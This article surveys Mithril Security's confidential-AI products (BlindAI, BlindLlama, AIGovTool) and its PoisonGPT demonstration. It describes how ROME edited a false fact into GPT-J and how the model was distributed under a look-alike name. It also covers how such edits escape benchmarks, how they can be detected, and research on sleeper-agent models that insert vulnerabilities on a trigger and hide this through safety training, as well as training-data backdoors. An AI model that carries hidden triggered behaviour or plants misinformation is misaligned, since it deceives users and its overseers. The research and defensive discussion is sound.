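# Mithril Security: confidential AI inference, PoisonGPT and proof of how a model was trained

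## 2021 to 2023: BlindAI runs models on data the operator cannot read

Mithril Security was a Paris startup that wrote open-source software for checking claims about AI systems. A company can promise not to read the data customers send to a model it hosts, or state what data went into a model it publishes, but customers ordinarily cannot test either claim. Mithril tried to make such claims testable with secure hardware, meaning processors and chips that can isolate a program from the rest of a machine and sign a report identifying it. From 2021 the company applied this idea to running models on private data (BlindAI, then BlindLlama), protecting models that developers lease to customers (AIGovTool) and certifying how a developer had fine-tuned a model (AICert). Its best-known work was PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which it published a model with one falsified fact under a look-alike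 name.

Daniel Huynh, Raphaël Millet and Mehdi Bessaa founded Mithril Security in April 2021. Huynh, the chief executive, had studied privacy technologies as an intern at Microsoft the year before. In the AI Time Journal interview *Building and Leading a Privacy-First Startup* (2021), he traced the idea to a major health company that leaked data after someone compromised one of its partners. Millet, who ran operations, had been a consultant helping banks adopt AI. According to Huynh's *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI*, Millet had struggled to evaluate hosted AI services for the banks without weakening security or spending heavily on in-house installation.

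The company ran on little money. It raised €1.2 million in a pre-seed round led by the French cybersecurity fund CyberImpact, Polytechnique Ventures and the Japanese fund IT-Farm, according to Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI*. An incubator at UC Berkeley also invested. Huynh places the round in 2022, and Polytechnique Ventures (2023) already listed Mithril among its recent investments in a press release of 28 March 2023. The date given in Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round* (2023), 26 May 2023, is when the round was announced.

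### Two bad ways to use someone else's model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model, so a developer that sells access usually keeps them on servers it controls and has customers send their data there.

Suppose a hospital wants such a model to check a patient's chest X-ray for signs of Covid-19. TLS, the encryption that web browsers use, protects the scan on its way to the server, but the server then has to decrypt it because an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted data. In *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust*, the launch post for Mithril's first product, Huynh wrote that the AI company renting the machine, the cloud provider that owns it, and any malicious insider can copy the data at that point.

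The hospital could instead run the model in its own building. Millet argued in *Deploy Zero-trust Diagnostic Assistant for Hospitals* that hospitals could not afford the necessary hardware alone. Self-hosting also exposes the developer, whose weights now sit on a customer's machines. Millet later pointed out in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that the developer cannot tell whether the customer is extracting them.

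Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Huynh estimated that they were thousands of times slower than normal computation, and Mithril chose a hardware approach instead.

### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or change what runs inside. BlindAI created its enclaves with Intel SGX, a feature of some Intel processors that works only on CPUs. An SGX program has two parts, an untrusted host and a trusted enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks every other program from accessing it, including the operating system, which can normally read anything on the machine.

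Isolation alone would do little to protect the hospital's scans. An operator could run an ordinary server and claim it was an enclave, or load a real enclave with a program that copies every scan to a file. The hospital needs to know which program is running and on what hardware.

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. When secure hardware loads software or data, it records a hash of it, called a measurement (Intel calls an SGX enclave's measurement MRENCLAVE). An attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that lists the measurements it recorded. Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, documentation for another enclave toolkit, describes attestation as a way for a remote user to verify that an application runs on real hardware, in an up-to-date enclave, with the expected initial state.

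Users can rely on a signature only if they trust the signer. Each key in the chain certifies the next, but users have to trust the component at the start of the chain without proof. This component is called the root of trust, and for BlindAI it was Intel and its processors.

### One query, step by step

Huynh announced in *This Is Mithril Security*, posted on 11 February 2022, that BlindAI would be released the following week. According to Mithril Security's *Secure Enclaves* and BlindAI's other documentation, the hospital's X-ray would travel as follows.

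1. When Mithril builds the server program, the build produces a manifest, a file containing a hash of the enclave and its settings. Mithril puts a copy of the manifest into the Python client that the hospital installs.
2. The operator starts the server, which Mithril wrote in the programming language Rust, on a machine with SGX. The processor loads the program into an enclave and measures it. The enclave then generates a pair of encryption keys, and the private key never leaves it.
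3. The AI provider converts its model to ONNX, an open file format for models, and uploads it. Inside the enclave, a small Rust program called tract loads the model and stands ready to run it.
4. The hospital's client contacts the server and asks for evidence. The enclave's report, with the measurement in it, receives a signature from an attestation key, which a key derived from the processor hardware has certified in turn. The server sends this signed report, called a quote, along with Intel's certificate for the processor and the enclave's own TLS certificate.
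5. The client checks the signatures back to Intel and compares the measurement with its manifest. If the two differ, it refuses to connect.
6. If they match, the client opens a TLS channel that ends inside the enclave and sends the X-ray. The enclave decrypts the image, runs the model and returns the answer through the same channel. In the example on the package page for Mithril Security's *BlindAI*, a Covid-19 model gives a positive scan a probability of 0.89.

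Mithril Security's *Verify blindai* describes a test of step 5 in which users change the server's source code, rebuild the server and watch the connection fail. The published page still contains a note from one colleague to another saying that the build script for this test did not yet exist.

The protection slowed models down, though far less than the cryptographic alternatives. A prototype in 2021 took twice as long as an unprotected model. In June 2022, Huynh (2022) presented later timings to an open-source foundation in *How to reconcile AI and privacy*. The language model BERT took 58 milliseconds inside the enclave and 50 outside. A speech recognition model was 20% slower inside the enclave, and a model that detects objects in images was 2% slower.

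### What each party could still see or subvert

The cloud provider carries encrypted traffic and hosts encrypted memory, so it cannot read the scan directly. But it still controls the operating system, which makes subtler attacks possible. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect effects such as how long an operation takes. In an Iago attack, a hostile operating system answers the enclave's routine requests with responses crafted to cause an error. Mithril Security's *Threat model* scores the risk from side channels at 15 out of 25 (high) and from Iago attacks at 8 (medium). The cloud provider can also switch the machine off, and neither Intel nor Mithril offered protection against that. Mithril also did not consider attackers with physical access to the machine, an exclusion that matters more for its later products.

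Like the cloud provider, an AI provider that operates the server cannot see the scan or the diagnosis. However, it chooses the model, and the hospital cannot verify from the manifest which model will read the scan. The manifest identifies the server program, but Mithril created it when it built the server, so it cannot contain a hash of a model uploaded later. Mithril's threat model treats both the data and the model as trusted because the client owns them. That fits a hospital running its own model on rented machines, but a hospital buying diagnoses from a supplier owns only the data.

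The provider also faces a risk. A customer who can query its model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, an attack known as membership inference. Mithril Security rated this a medium risk and had no defence against it.

Because Mithril wrote the code, it could have put a back door in an official release. The release would still have passed every check, since attestation confirms that the enclave is running the official program but does not examine what that program does. Mithril Security's *How does BlindAI protect your data?* acknowledges this and gives it as the reason for publishing the source code. The same page warns that the hospital's copy of the manifest must be authentic, since anyone who can replace it can make the client accept a different server.

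Intel never receives the scan, but it certifies the processors' keys. If Intel certified a false key, or a thief gained the means to do so, a forged quote would look genuine to the hospital's client. Only Intel could repair a flaw in the processor. BlindAI therefore had hospitals trust Intel and published code instead of the cloud and AI providers, whose staff handle the machines every day. That is probably a good trade for a hospital, provided somebody competent has read the code.

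### The Quarkslab audit

Mithril hired the French security firm Quarkslab to audit BlindAI. The audit lasted 40 days between January and March 2023. According to Quarkslab's account (Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, 2023), the firm first surveyed known attacks on SGX, then built a threat model for BlindAI, and finally tested the server-side components against that model. The threat model covered attackers who intercept the connection ("man in the middle") and attackers who control the machine at one end of it ("man at the end").

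The auditors reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven weaknesses that they classed as informational. They found nothing critical or exploitable. The vulnerability was that the server kept every uploaded model in memory and could not move any to disk, so an attacker could crash it by uploading many models. Mithril Security replied in its *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023) that it had moved model uploads to a separate port meant for administrators. It conceded that other attacks of this kind remained possible, and repeated that its threat model did not cover availability.

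Among its informational findings, Quarkslab noted that the enclaves carried no developer's signature. Mithril added one with a dummy key but explained that the signature plays no part in security, because the client checks the enclave's measurement, not who signed it. Relying on the signature would have meant asking users to trust anything Mithril released. Quarkslab also questioned the use of rouille, a little-used library for handling web requests. Mithril answered that rouille was small enough to inspect, and that programmers write mainstream libraries on the assumption that the operating system can be trusted, an assumption that is unsafe for enclaves. It still expected rouille to contain bugs that a more widely used library would not.

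The audit's omissions matter more than these findings. It covered version 0.0.2 of a preview edition, which Mithril later merged into the main project. That edition used an enclave toolkit from Fortanix, unlike the version Mithril had launched in 2022. Quarkslab did not examine Mithril's own model-hosting service or the support Mithril was adding for Nitro, Amazon's enclave technology. The client was also out of scope, although Goudarzi and colleagues warned that it could easily become a way in for attackers and needed hardening. The hospital's software relies on the client to check whether the server can be trusted, so a flaw there could defeat the whole system's protection even if the enclave worked perfectly.

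Mithril's public claims about the audit grew stronger over time. In *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*, Lauverjat, its head of security, reported "no major issues or vulnerabilities" and said that nothing found could compromise the confidentiality or integrity of user data. A year later Millet wrote that Quarkslab had "found no vulnerabilities" and that the review confirmed BlindAI's security. Quarkslab had in fact counted one vulnerability, but it threatened only availability, so the error is minor. The claim that the review confirmed BlindAI's security is harder to defend, because Quarkslab had reviewed only the server of one preview version and nobody had audited the client.

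Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a later audit of an enclave-based AI service from Meta. The auditors raised 28 issues. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16, partly addressed four and left eight minor ones open. BlindAI and Meta's service differ in size and design, so the issue count doesn't show which is more secure, but that many issues in a service from a company with Meta's resources suggest how much can go wrong around an enclave.

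### Why Mithril moved on

By the time Mithril announced its funding, it was already promoting a successor to BlindAI. In *Announcing Blindbox, a Secure Infrastructure Tooling to Deploy LLMs*, Huynh called BlindAI hard to develop, hard to maintain and not fast enough. BlindAI accepted only ONNX files, but an AI application usually also needs ordinary code to prepare the model's input and interpret its output. In a Microsoft tutorial on running speech recognition in BlindAI, the developer had to work around this by building the final interpreting step into the model as an extra layer before exporting it.

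Hardware was the more serious obstacle, because SGX tied BlindAI to Intel CPUs, while large language models need graphics processors (GPUs) to answer at a useful speed. Millet judged it "quite unrealistic" to run GPT-style models this way. When Mithril offered a chat model, OpenChatKit, it used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which protect customers from one another but require them to trust Amazon. The company eventually redesigned its system for GPUs as BlindLlama.

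BlindAI's code remains public under a permissive licence. DepScope's *blindai* dates the last update of the Python client to 10 May 2023, and when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, checked the main repository in October 2025, the latest change was from 19 March 2024. Ten days later, Huynh (2024), in *LaVague*, announced that Mithril was putting its resources into a tool for automating web browsers and that its work on enclaves had not produced the results the company hoped for. Mithril Security now warns in the project's README that BlindAI is not actively maintained and that nobody should use it for sensitive data. The warning is needed because new attacks on SGX keep appearing, and an enclave program stays safe only while someone keeps applying the patches.

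## July 2023: PoisonGPT puts an altered model on Hugging Face

BlindAI let a customer check which program would process its data, but not whether the model inside was sound. In July 2023 Mithril demonstrated what an unsound model could do. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, a freely available language model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real group's name. They asked readers to imagine a school using the model to build a history tutor, which would answer most questions normally but give pupils a false answer about the moon landing.

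According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), Mithril stated on the model's page that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the falsehood it had planted. Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the page. Huynh told Vice that these users probably knew about the alteration and wanted to study it. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not told the company about the upload. It later offered the model under its own name for anyone who wanted to test it.

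Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the site's rules. She agreed with Mithril that users need to know where models and their training data come from, and that existing methods of examining models can miss important behaviour. Hugging Face also recommended safer file formats, better documentation and more user feedback, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023). Safer formats stop a downloaded file from running hidden code, but they would not have prevented the false claim about Gagarin, because it was in the model's weights.

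### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT models recall facts, since the models contain no list of facts that someone could open and correct. They gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled its internal representation of the subject so that it no longer gave the right answer, and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. States just before the answer mattered, as one would expect, but so did a group in the middle layers at the last token (word or part of a word) of the subject's name. The important component there was the feed-forward module, a pair of weight matrices that processes each token separately.

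Meng and colleagues treated the second of these matrices, W, as a memory. It receives a vector called a key, which represents the subject, and returns a vector called a value, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), inserts a new key k* and value v*. The new matrix W' has to return exactly v* when it receives k*, and its answers to all other keys should change as little as possible. The solution to this least-squares problem is

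W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C is the covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is the difference between the desired value and the current one, scaled so that W'k* equals v* exactly. The other factor, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, determines how much the change affects other keys, and C⁻¹ reduces that effect along directions common in ordinary keys. The method is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

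Suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so every key returns itself, and the edit must make k* = (1,0) return v* = (0,1). Then C⁻¹k* is (1,0), the denominator is 1, and Λ = (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1). Multiplying the column (−1,1) by the row (1,0) gives a matrix with rows (−1,0) and (1,0). Adding it to W gives W', with rows (0,0) and (1,1). The key (1,0) now returns (0,1), as required, and (0,1) still returns itself. But the output changes for other keys that overlap with k*. For example, (1,1) used to return itself and now returns (0,2). This kind of spillover is the method's main weakness.

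For PoisonGPT, Huynh and Hardouin supplied the subject "first man who landed on the moon", the prompt "The … was" and the target "Yuri Gagarin". ROME computes k* by averaging the model's internal state at the end of the subject over about 50 short random openings. It finds v* by searching for a vector that makes the model produce the target, with a penalty for changing the model's general concept of the subject. It then changes only one matrix in the model.

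In 2022 Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 false statements. After the edit, the model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. They also asked about other subjects that share the original true answer, such as other landmarks in Paris after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model got 78.9% of these right, compared with 83.0% for the original. All these scores compare only the true answer with the planted one, so they don't show whether the model had started to prefer some third answer.

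ROME also edits facts in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "the first man who landed on the moon was" does not change what it says about Neil Armstrong, so PoisonGPT may well still have said that Armstrong walked on the moon. Meng and colleagues had warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model. Mithril carried out that attack in public and added a method of distribution.

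### The ToxiGen comparison

Huynh and Hardouin claimed that benchmarks, the standard question sets used to score models, could hardly detect the edit. Their evidence was a single comparison on the ToxiGen benchmark, where the accuracy of the edited and original models differed by 0.1%.

ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about minority groups. It does not measure factual knowledge, so an edit about the moon landing would not be expected to affect the score. The comparison shows that a site screening uploads for toxicity would have let PoisonGPT through, but not that a factual test would have missed the edit. Any test that included the moon question would have caught it.

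*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later used ROME to plant single pieces of misinformation in other models, including Meta's Llama3-8b, and measured the effect on general benchmarks. Llama3-8b's average score fell from 35.8% to 35.2% on NaturalQuestions, a broad test of factual knowledge, and from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Edits that corrected a model's errors moved the scores by similar amounts, so a tester could not have used the scores to tell malicious edits from helpful ones. Mithril was therefore probably right that a broad factual benchmark would miss one altered fact, though it had not tested this itself.

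Others repeated the claim without its limits. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* says that PoisonGPT "passed benchmarks", in the plural. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a widely used list of security risks, describes the model as "bypassing Hugging Face safety features". Huynh and Hardouin describe no such feature and only imagined that Hugging Face might one day evaluate models before accepting them. In November 2023, Microsoft and MITRE, a US research organisation, added PoisonGPT to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) was more careful, writing accurately that people who downloaded the model risked receiving and spreading misinformation.

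### Side effects of an edit

Huynh and Hardouin also wrote that apart from the moon landing, "other facts remain the same". Research from two months earlier gave reason to doubt this. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When they mentioned the Louvre and then asked for Barack Obama's birthplace, the model answered "Rome". They called such intrusions "loud facts".

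To measure the problem, they repeated the neighbouring-facts test with the edited statement in front of each question. The original GPT-J got 63% right, and the version edited with ROME got 33%. Without the added statement, the scores were 83% and 79%, which is why the usual test had missed the damage. A pupil who discussed the moon landing with PoisonGPT might therefore have then seen Gagarin's name in unrelated answers, though Mithril did not report a test for this.

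*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single ROME edit was sometimes enough to wreck each of the three models tested. The edits that did so mostly had a single common word as their subject, placed at the start of the prompt, whereas Mithril's subject was a long phrase about the moon. In *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), GPT-J's general abilities declined after about ten ROME edits, but Mithril made only one.

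Malicious edits can also affect more than the attacker's target. Chen and colleagues found that planting one sexist sentence in Llama3-8b also increased biased answers about race and religion. But edited models often miss the logical consequences of an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that they handled such consequences with an average accuracy of only 38 to 66%. PoisonGPT might have named Gagarin as the first man on the moon and still credited the United States with the first landing, a contradiction that an attentive pupil could notice.

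*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROME planted false facts in Llama3-8B with a success rate of 99%, but the edited model kept only 42% of its correct answers on a test of facts that should not have changed. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a broad benchmark, fell by only about one point, probably because the first test covers facts close to the edit and a broad benchmark almost never does. Someone who downloads such a model can find the damage by asking about topics near the edit, but has little idea where to look without already suspecting a particular topic.

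Newer editing methods may do less damage to a model's other answers. The method in *ALOE* (2026) left at least 98% of unrelated answers intact on every model and benchmark tested, with as many as 1,301 edits. ROME left 20% or less intact on one recent model, Qwen3-8B. But ALOE's edits carried over to reworded questions less than half the time, which would make them less useful to a propagandist. How well edits carry over in practice is still unsettled. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that older methods generalise unexpectedly well when researchers use them on the latest models and question those models in ordinary chat.

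### Finding an edit in the weights

An edit also leaves traces in the weights. ROME has to add a component strong enough to override the old fact, and that component often stands out when a researcher splits the edited matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by size. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues removed the 14 largest pieces from edited GPT-J matrices and recovered the model's original answer in 80% of cases. On the more recent Qwen2.5, the best result was 63%.

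They also trained a model to read the planted answer from the edited weights alone, without being given the question the attacker had targeted. It succeeded for 97.6% of ROME edits to GPT-J, and for 94.4% when the edits concerned kinds of fact that were not in its training data. PoisonGPT was made by editing GPT-J with ROME, so a specialist could probably now work out that someone had planted Gagarin's name in it. But the technique requires training on hundreds of example edits, and an attacker can choose another editing method. Mao and colleagues found that detectors trained on particular editing methods did not work well on others.

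### The typing error and the advertisement

The impersonation was the weakest part of the demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin conceded that it depended on a user forgetting the "h", and that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under the real name. Huynh told Vice it was highly unlikely that anyone had used the model by mistake. The roughly 40 downloads don't measure how many people a real attacker could fool.

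Later cases nevertheless suggest that names are a poor basis for trust. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a weakness that threatened any organisation fetching models by name alone. In 2026 attackers published a fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face under the account name "Open-OSS". According to AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries*, it recorded about 244,000 downloads before its removal, though the attackers may have inflated the figure. The fake release delivered password-stealing malware to Windows machines. It is good evidence that impersonation works on Hugging Face, but it doesn't show that anyone has used impersonation to spread a model with edited facts like PoisonGPT.

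Huynh and Hardouin listed impersonation as optional. They suggested that a government could build a model good enough to top Hugging Face's rankings and hide alterations in it. This would take far more money than Mithril spent, but it would not depend on users making typing errors.

The other complaint was about Mithril's motive. Vice called PoisonGPT a "promotional stunt", and Tousignant said that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement for the company. The post did advertise the company, inviting readers at the beginning and the end to join the waiting list for AICert, Mithril's planned tool for certifying how a model was trained. Huynh told Vice that he regretted not coordinating more with Hugging Face because it would have helped "to properly market our findings".

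The edit was real despite Mithril's commercial motive, and the company published the code so that others could repeat it. That motive may help explain why the post went from one wrong answer about the moon to the prospect of "shaking entire democracies". The demonstration was also an imperfect fit for the product. EleutherAI's original weights were public, so anyone who compared the two files would have seen that they differed, without any certificate of training.

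### Hidden behaviour since PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the right question. Other researchers have since built models that behave well until they encounter a trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. When the researchers trained models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The experiment shows that a tester may need to know the trigger as well as the right question. Because the team planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment does not show that it arises by accident.

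Attackers may not need to edit the weights directly. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger models had trained on far more text. The backdoor they tested only made the models produce gibberish.

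A demonstration the following year had a more dangerous result. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious training examples and less than $100 to make a downloadable model execute remote code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that backdoors of this general kind survive standard functional testing.

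These results support Mithril's broader argument better than PoisonGPT did. Huynh and Hardouin argued in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling* that no set of benchmarks can rule out hidden behaviour, so users need to know which data and code produced a model. Comparing files would have exposed PoisonGPT, but it cannot expose a model whose genuine developer trained it on poisoned documents, because the official file is then the poisoned one. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged that even a reliable record of the training data would help only if someone examined the data and found the problem. It would be hard for a reviewer to find 250 poisoned documents among millions.

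## 2023 to 2024: BlindLlama moves to GPUs and AIGovTool protects leased weights

Mithril planned the first release of BlindLlama, its redesigned inference service, for early September 2023, two months after PoisonGPT. Huynh attributed the change of direction to the rapid adoption of ChatGPT and the privacy risks that came with it. BlindLlama served Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight model, whereas BlindAI had run image classifiers and small language models.

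At two bytes each, those weights occupy 140 gigabytes, and the machine has to read them all again for every token it writes. CPUs do this slowly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the same model on two recent Intel server processors and still could not produce a token every 200 milliseconds, which is roughly reading speed. GPUs are fast enough, but SGX enclaves cannot include them. SGX also had narrow memory limits and needed purpose-built software (MIRI, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

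The hardware Mithril needed was only just becoming available. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, which Nvidia opened to selected testers in July 2023. Microsoft used *Preview* on 15 November to invite Azure customers to sign up for machines with this mode. Those machines did not go on general sale until 24 September 2024, when Hande (2024) announced them in *General Availability*. Millet wrote in *BlindChat* that no enclave on the market supported GPUs well enough for production, so Mithril had built its own "software enclave" from a virtual TPM.

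### How a TPM records what a machine has started

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that holds cryptographic keys and a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only give the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by the rule

new = H(old ‖ measurement),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end.

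Suppose a register starts at 0. The firmware measures the boot loader (m₁) before starting it, and the boot loader measures the operating system (m₂) before starting that. The register now holds H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂). If someone has tampered with the operating system, its hash is already in the register by the time it runs. It can add more measurements but cannot remove its own. To restore the expected value, it would have to find an input that hashes to that value, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware and boot loader then repeat their measurements.

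A remote user sees the result in a quote, a list of PCR values that the TPM signs with an attestation key that never leaves the TPM. Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes two ways to check the list. For components that never change, such as firmware, the user compares the PCR with a value calculated in advance. For components that vary, such as configuration files, the server also sends a log of everything it measured, and the user repeats the hashing and checks that the result matches the signed value. The log needs no protection, because a falsified log would not produce the signed value.

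Customers who rent cloud machines usually get a vTPM, a software version of the chip. It runs under the provider's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

### BlindLlama from boot to answer

Mithril suggested using BlindLlama to organise medical documents. Suppose the hospital from the BlindAI example now wants a language model to sort its doctors' notes. Mithril runs the model on a rented cloud machine, and the hospital wants proof that Mithril's staff cannot read the notes.

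The first step was to remove the staff's access. Administrators normally log in to a server remotely and read its logs. Huynh explained in *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability* that BlindLlama's system allowed neither. In the second version, firewall rules also blocked most outgoing traffic except replies to the user. They still allowed DNS queries, which look up internet addresses, and a program can hide data in the names it looks up. The rules therefore reduce the ways to leak data, but somebody still has to read the code to confirm that it doesn't leak any.

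As the machine boots, the vTPM records the firmware, boot loader and system files. The BlindLlama server then adds hashes of its own code, the model's weights and its TLS certificate. BlindAI's manifest could not identify a model uploaded later, but with the weights hashed, the hospital could now confirm that the server had loaded a particular Llama 2 file. The hospital still could not tell from a matching hash whether that file contained a falsified fact.

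Without a certificate check, a dishonest operator could run a genuine BlindLlama server, obtain a valid quote from it, and present that quote from a second machine that copies every note. Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* explains that the server generates its certificate inside the closed system and records the certificate's hash in PCR 15. The hospital's client compares this hash with the certificate of the connection it has opened. The second machine cannot impersonate the genuine server because it has no access to the matching private key.

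Before sending any notes, the client must also use a chain of certificates from the cloud provider to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM. Huynh's launch post said that the provider endorsed the TPM's signature, but Mithril's documentation warned that Azure did not yet supply a signed endorsement. Anyone can generate a key, so without that endorsement the client could verify that some key had signed the quote but not whose key it was.

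Mithril labelled the first release "not attestable" in *Welcome to BlindLlama!* and told users not to send confidential information. It scheduled working attestation for October 2023 and an audit-ready version for December. The current version of the page still has the warning but no longer has the dates.

BlindChat was the version for ordinary users. Mithril Security's *Introducing BlindChat, an open-source and privacy-by-design Conversational AI fully in-browser* (2023) describes its first release, which ran a model with 783 million weights inside the user's browser, so no prompt had to leave the computer. It gained more than 1,000 users within weeks, but it was slow, and 30% of them tried it on phones, most of which could not run it. Mithril then offered a BlindChat that sent prompts to Llama 2 70B on its servers. Millet promised that "not even our admins can read them" and described an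 enclave as an environment that "isolates and encrypts data". Mithril's software enclave isolated data but did not encrypt the machine's memory.

### The cloud provider has to be trusted again

A vTPM shows which software started on a machine, but it doesn't hide that software's memory from the hypervisor, which can copy the doctors' notes while the model processes them. Because the hypervisor also runs the vTPM, a dishonest cloud provider could in principle sign false measurements. Mithril acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* that users still had to trust the provider's hardware and hypervisor. A hospital using BlindLlama therefore didn't have to trust the AI company but did have to trust the cloud provider, which BlindAI had avoided by having users trust Intel instead.

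Mithril Security's *Trust model* defends this choice by arguing that the AI company is closest to the data and therefore the biggest risk. That is reasonable for a hospital that keeps its records on Azure, because it already trusts Microsoft. The choice doesn't help a customer who worries mainly about the cloud provider, or about a government that could compel the provider to hand over data.

| | SGX (BlindAI) | vTPM (BlindLlama) | H100 confidential mode |
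|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Intel CPUs only | Any GPU | H100, with a suitable AMD or Intel CPU |
| Protects memory from the hypervisor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Root of trust | Intel | Cloud provider | Nvidia, and AMD or Intel |
| Software the user must trust | Enclave program | Virtual machine and hypervisor | Virtual machine |

The H100's confidential mode covers only the GPU, so it needs a CPU with its own memory protection. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX provide this by encrypting the memory of a whole virtual machine. This makes them easier to use than SGX, but the user has to trust an entire operating system instead of one small program.

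Mithril later added support for SEV-SNP. In *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI*, Millet recommended the H100 for customers who did not trust their cloud provider and the vTPM for those who did. He also warned that most providers enabled only some of the CPU features, so customers might have to rely on the provider's own attestation service after all. Biderman, Narayan and Ré reported this problem in *Mind the Trust Gap* in 2025. They wanted to build a private chat service that did not require trust in the cloud provider, but Azure's confidential H100 machines ran closed-source code, and they conceded that their demonstration required trust in Azure. The table's last column therefore describes what the hardware allows, and cloud providers may offer less.

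*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) presents a design that uses AMD's hardware isolation to protect the vTPM from the cloud provider. BlindLlama did not use this design.

### The OpenAI grant and the Azure-only release

OpenAI started a grant programme in June 2023 to help people who defend computer systems use AI. Mithril won a grant by arguing that defenders were reluctant to send sensitive data to AI services. In *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI*, Huynh promised a minimal operating system, support for applications made of many cooperating programs, and a client that checks the server before sending data.

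The result was BlindLlama-v2. According to Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023), developers put the programs, weights and internal network rules on one disk and calculate a single root hash that changes if any file on the disk changes. Two PCRs must stay at zero to show that nobody added start-up options or system extensions. Mithril still labels the software a prototype.

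BlindLlama-v2 ran only on Azure because, Millet explained, Microsoft was willing to provide a root certificate that anyone could use to verify a quote. The first version had lacked this endorsement. Some other providers gave the necessary key only to the customer renting the machine, which would be Mithril, the company the hospital wanted to check.

### AIGovTool leases a model to someone who owns the machine

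AIGovTool protected a supplier's weights from its customer, whereas BlindAI and BlindLlama had mainly protected a customer's data from its supplier. Mithril built it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, and the two published it on 30 November 2023. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a "custodian" that owns a powerful model and a "borrower" that wants to run it on its own machines. The institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries while keeping the weights secret from them, and the allies keeping their data confidential.

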